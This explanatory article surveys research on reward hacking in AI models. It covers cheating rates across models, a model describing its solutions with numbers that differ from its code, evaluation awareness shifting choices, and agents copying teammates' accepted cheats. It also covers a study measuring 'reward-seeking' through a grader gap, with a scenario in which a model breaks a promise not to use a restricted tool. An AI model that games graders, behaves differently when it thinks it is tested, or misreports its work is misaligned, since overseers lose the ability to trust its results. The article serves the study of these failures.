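On a wider set of environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives them the same score. Peralice at first suspected that the graders had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, but then found that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. A count of obvious hacks would have missed these inaccurate descriptions.

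When Anthropic looked inside the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that recognising a test had influenced a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (Cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

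Agents also cheat more often when they see other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

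Vaid changed what the agents saw but not their training. Unless two models are tested under exactly the same conditions, a difference in their cheating rates may therefore reflect the test set-up as much as the rewards used to train them.

### Doing what the grader rewards

Sensitivity to tests could come from training, if a model learns to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

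Asking a model what it cares about is unreliable, so Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs and watched what it did. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain programming style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is then

grader gap = use of the style when the grader wants it − use of the style when the leadership wants it.

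If the first copy used the style in 75% of its programs and the second in 35%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the leadership would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that had read only about the grader might adopt the style assuming that users wanted it too.

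Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

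They then tested honesty. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late-stage model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early-stage model's behaviour depended much less on this belief.

This is a problem for any test of reward hacking. A reward-seeking model would score well on Gray Swan's scenarios if it thought they were tests of honesty, but it might still cheat where it expected only the result to count. Reward-seeking could explain Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7%, but so could ordinary caution in a suspicious situation. Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished versions of an older model, so we can't tell from their measurements how strongly current released models seek reward.

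Reward-seeking also weakens the case for using earlier rewards to prevent reward hacking, because a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards could do the same when each step is graded. Penalties have a related weakness, since they may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare reward schedules, so it is still unclear whether a single final score encourages reward-seeking more than frequent scores do.

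### The missing training records

Gray Swan's table can't isolate the effect of reward timing, because no two models in it are known to differ only in when they were rewarded during training. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from different companies and probably differ in size, data, the quality of their training checks and how detected hacks were treated. Any of these could account for part of the 62-point difference. The developers have mostly not published which rewards they used or when they gave them.

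OpenAI's two cases show that added rewards can cause trouble in real products, but they don't settle the matter either. Like the collected cases from games, they don't include a count of the rewards that did no visible harm, and both come from a single developer that chose to publish them.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures on cheating in AI evaluations as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about how any model behaves. It had people check each case of successful cheating, which removes false alarms but does not find cases the tool missed.

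Developers could follow the example of the goblin audit by comparing outputs in their own records that contain a hack with honest outputs for the same task, to see which reward terms scored the hack higher. That would identify a faulty term, but not the effect of reward timing. MacDiarmid and colleagues could connect hacking to wider misbehaviour because they controlled the training. METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after serious incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
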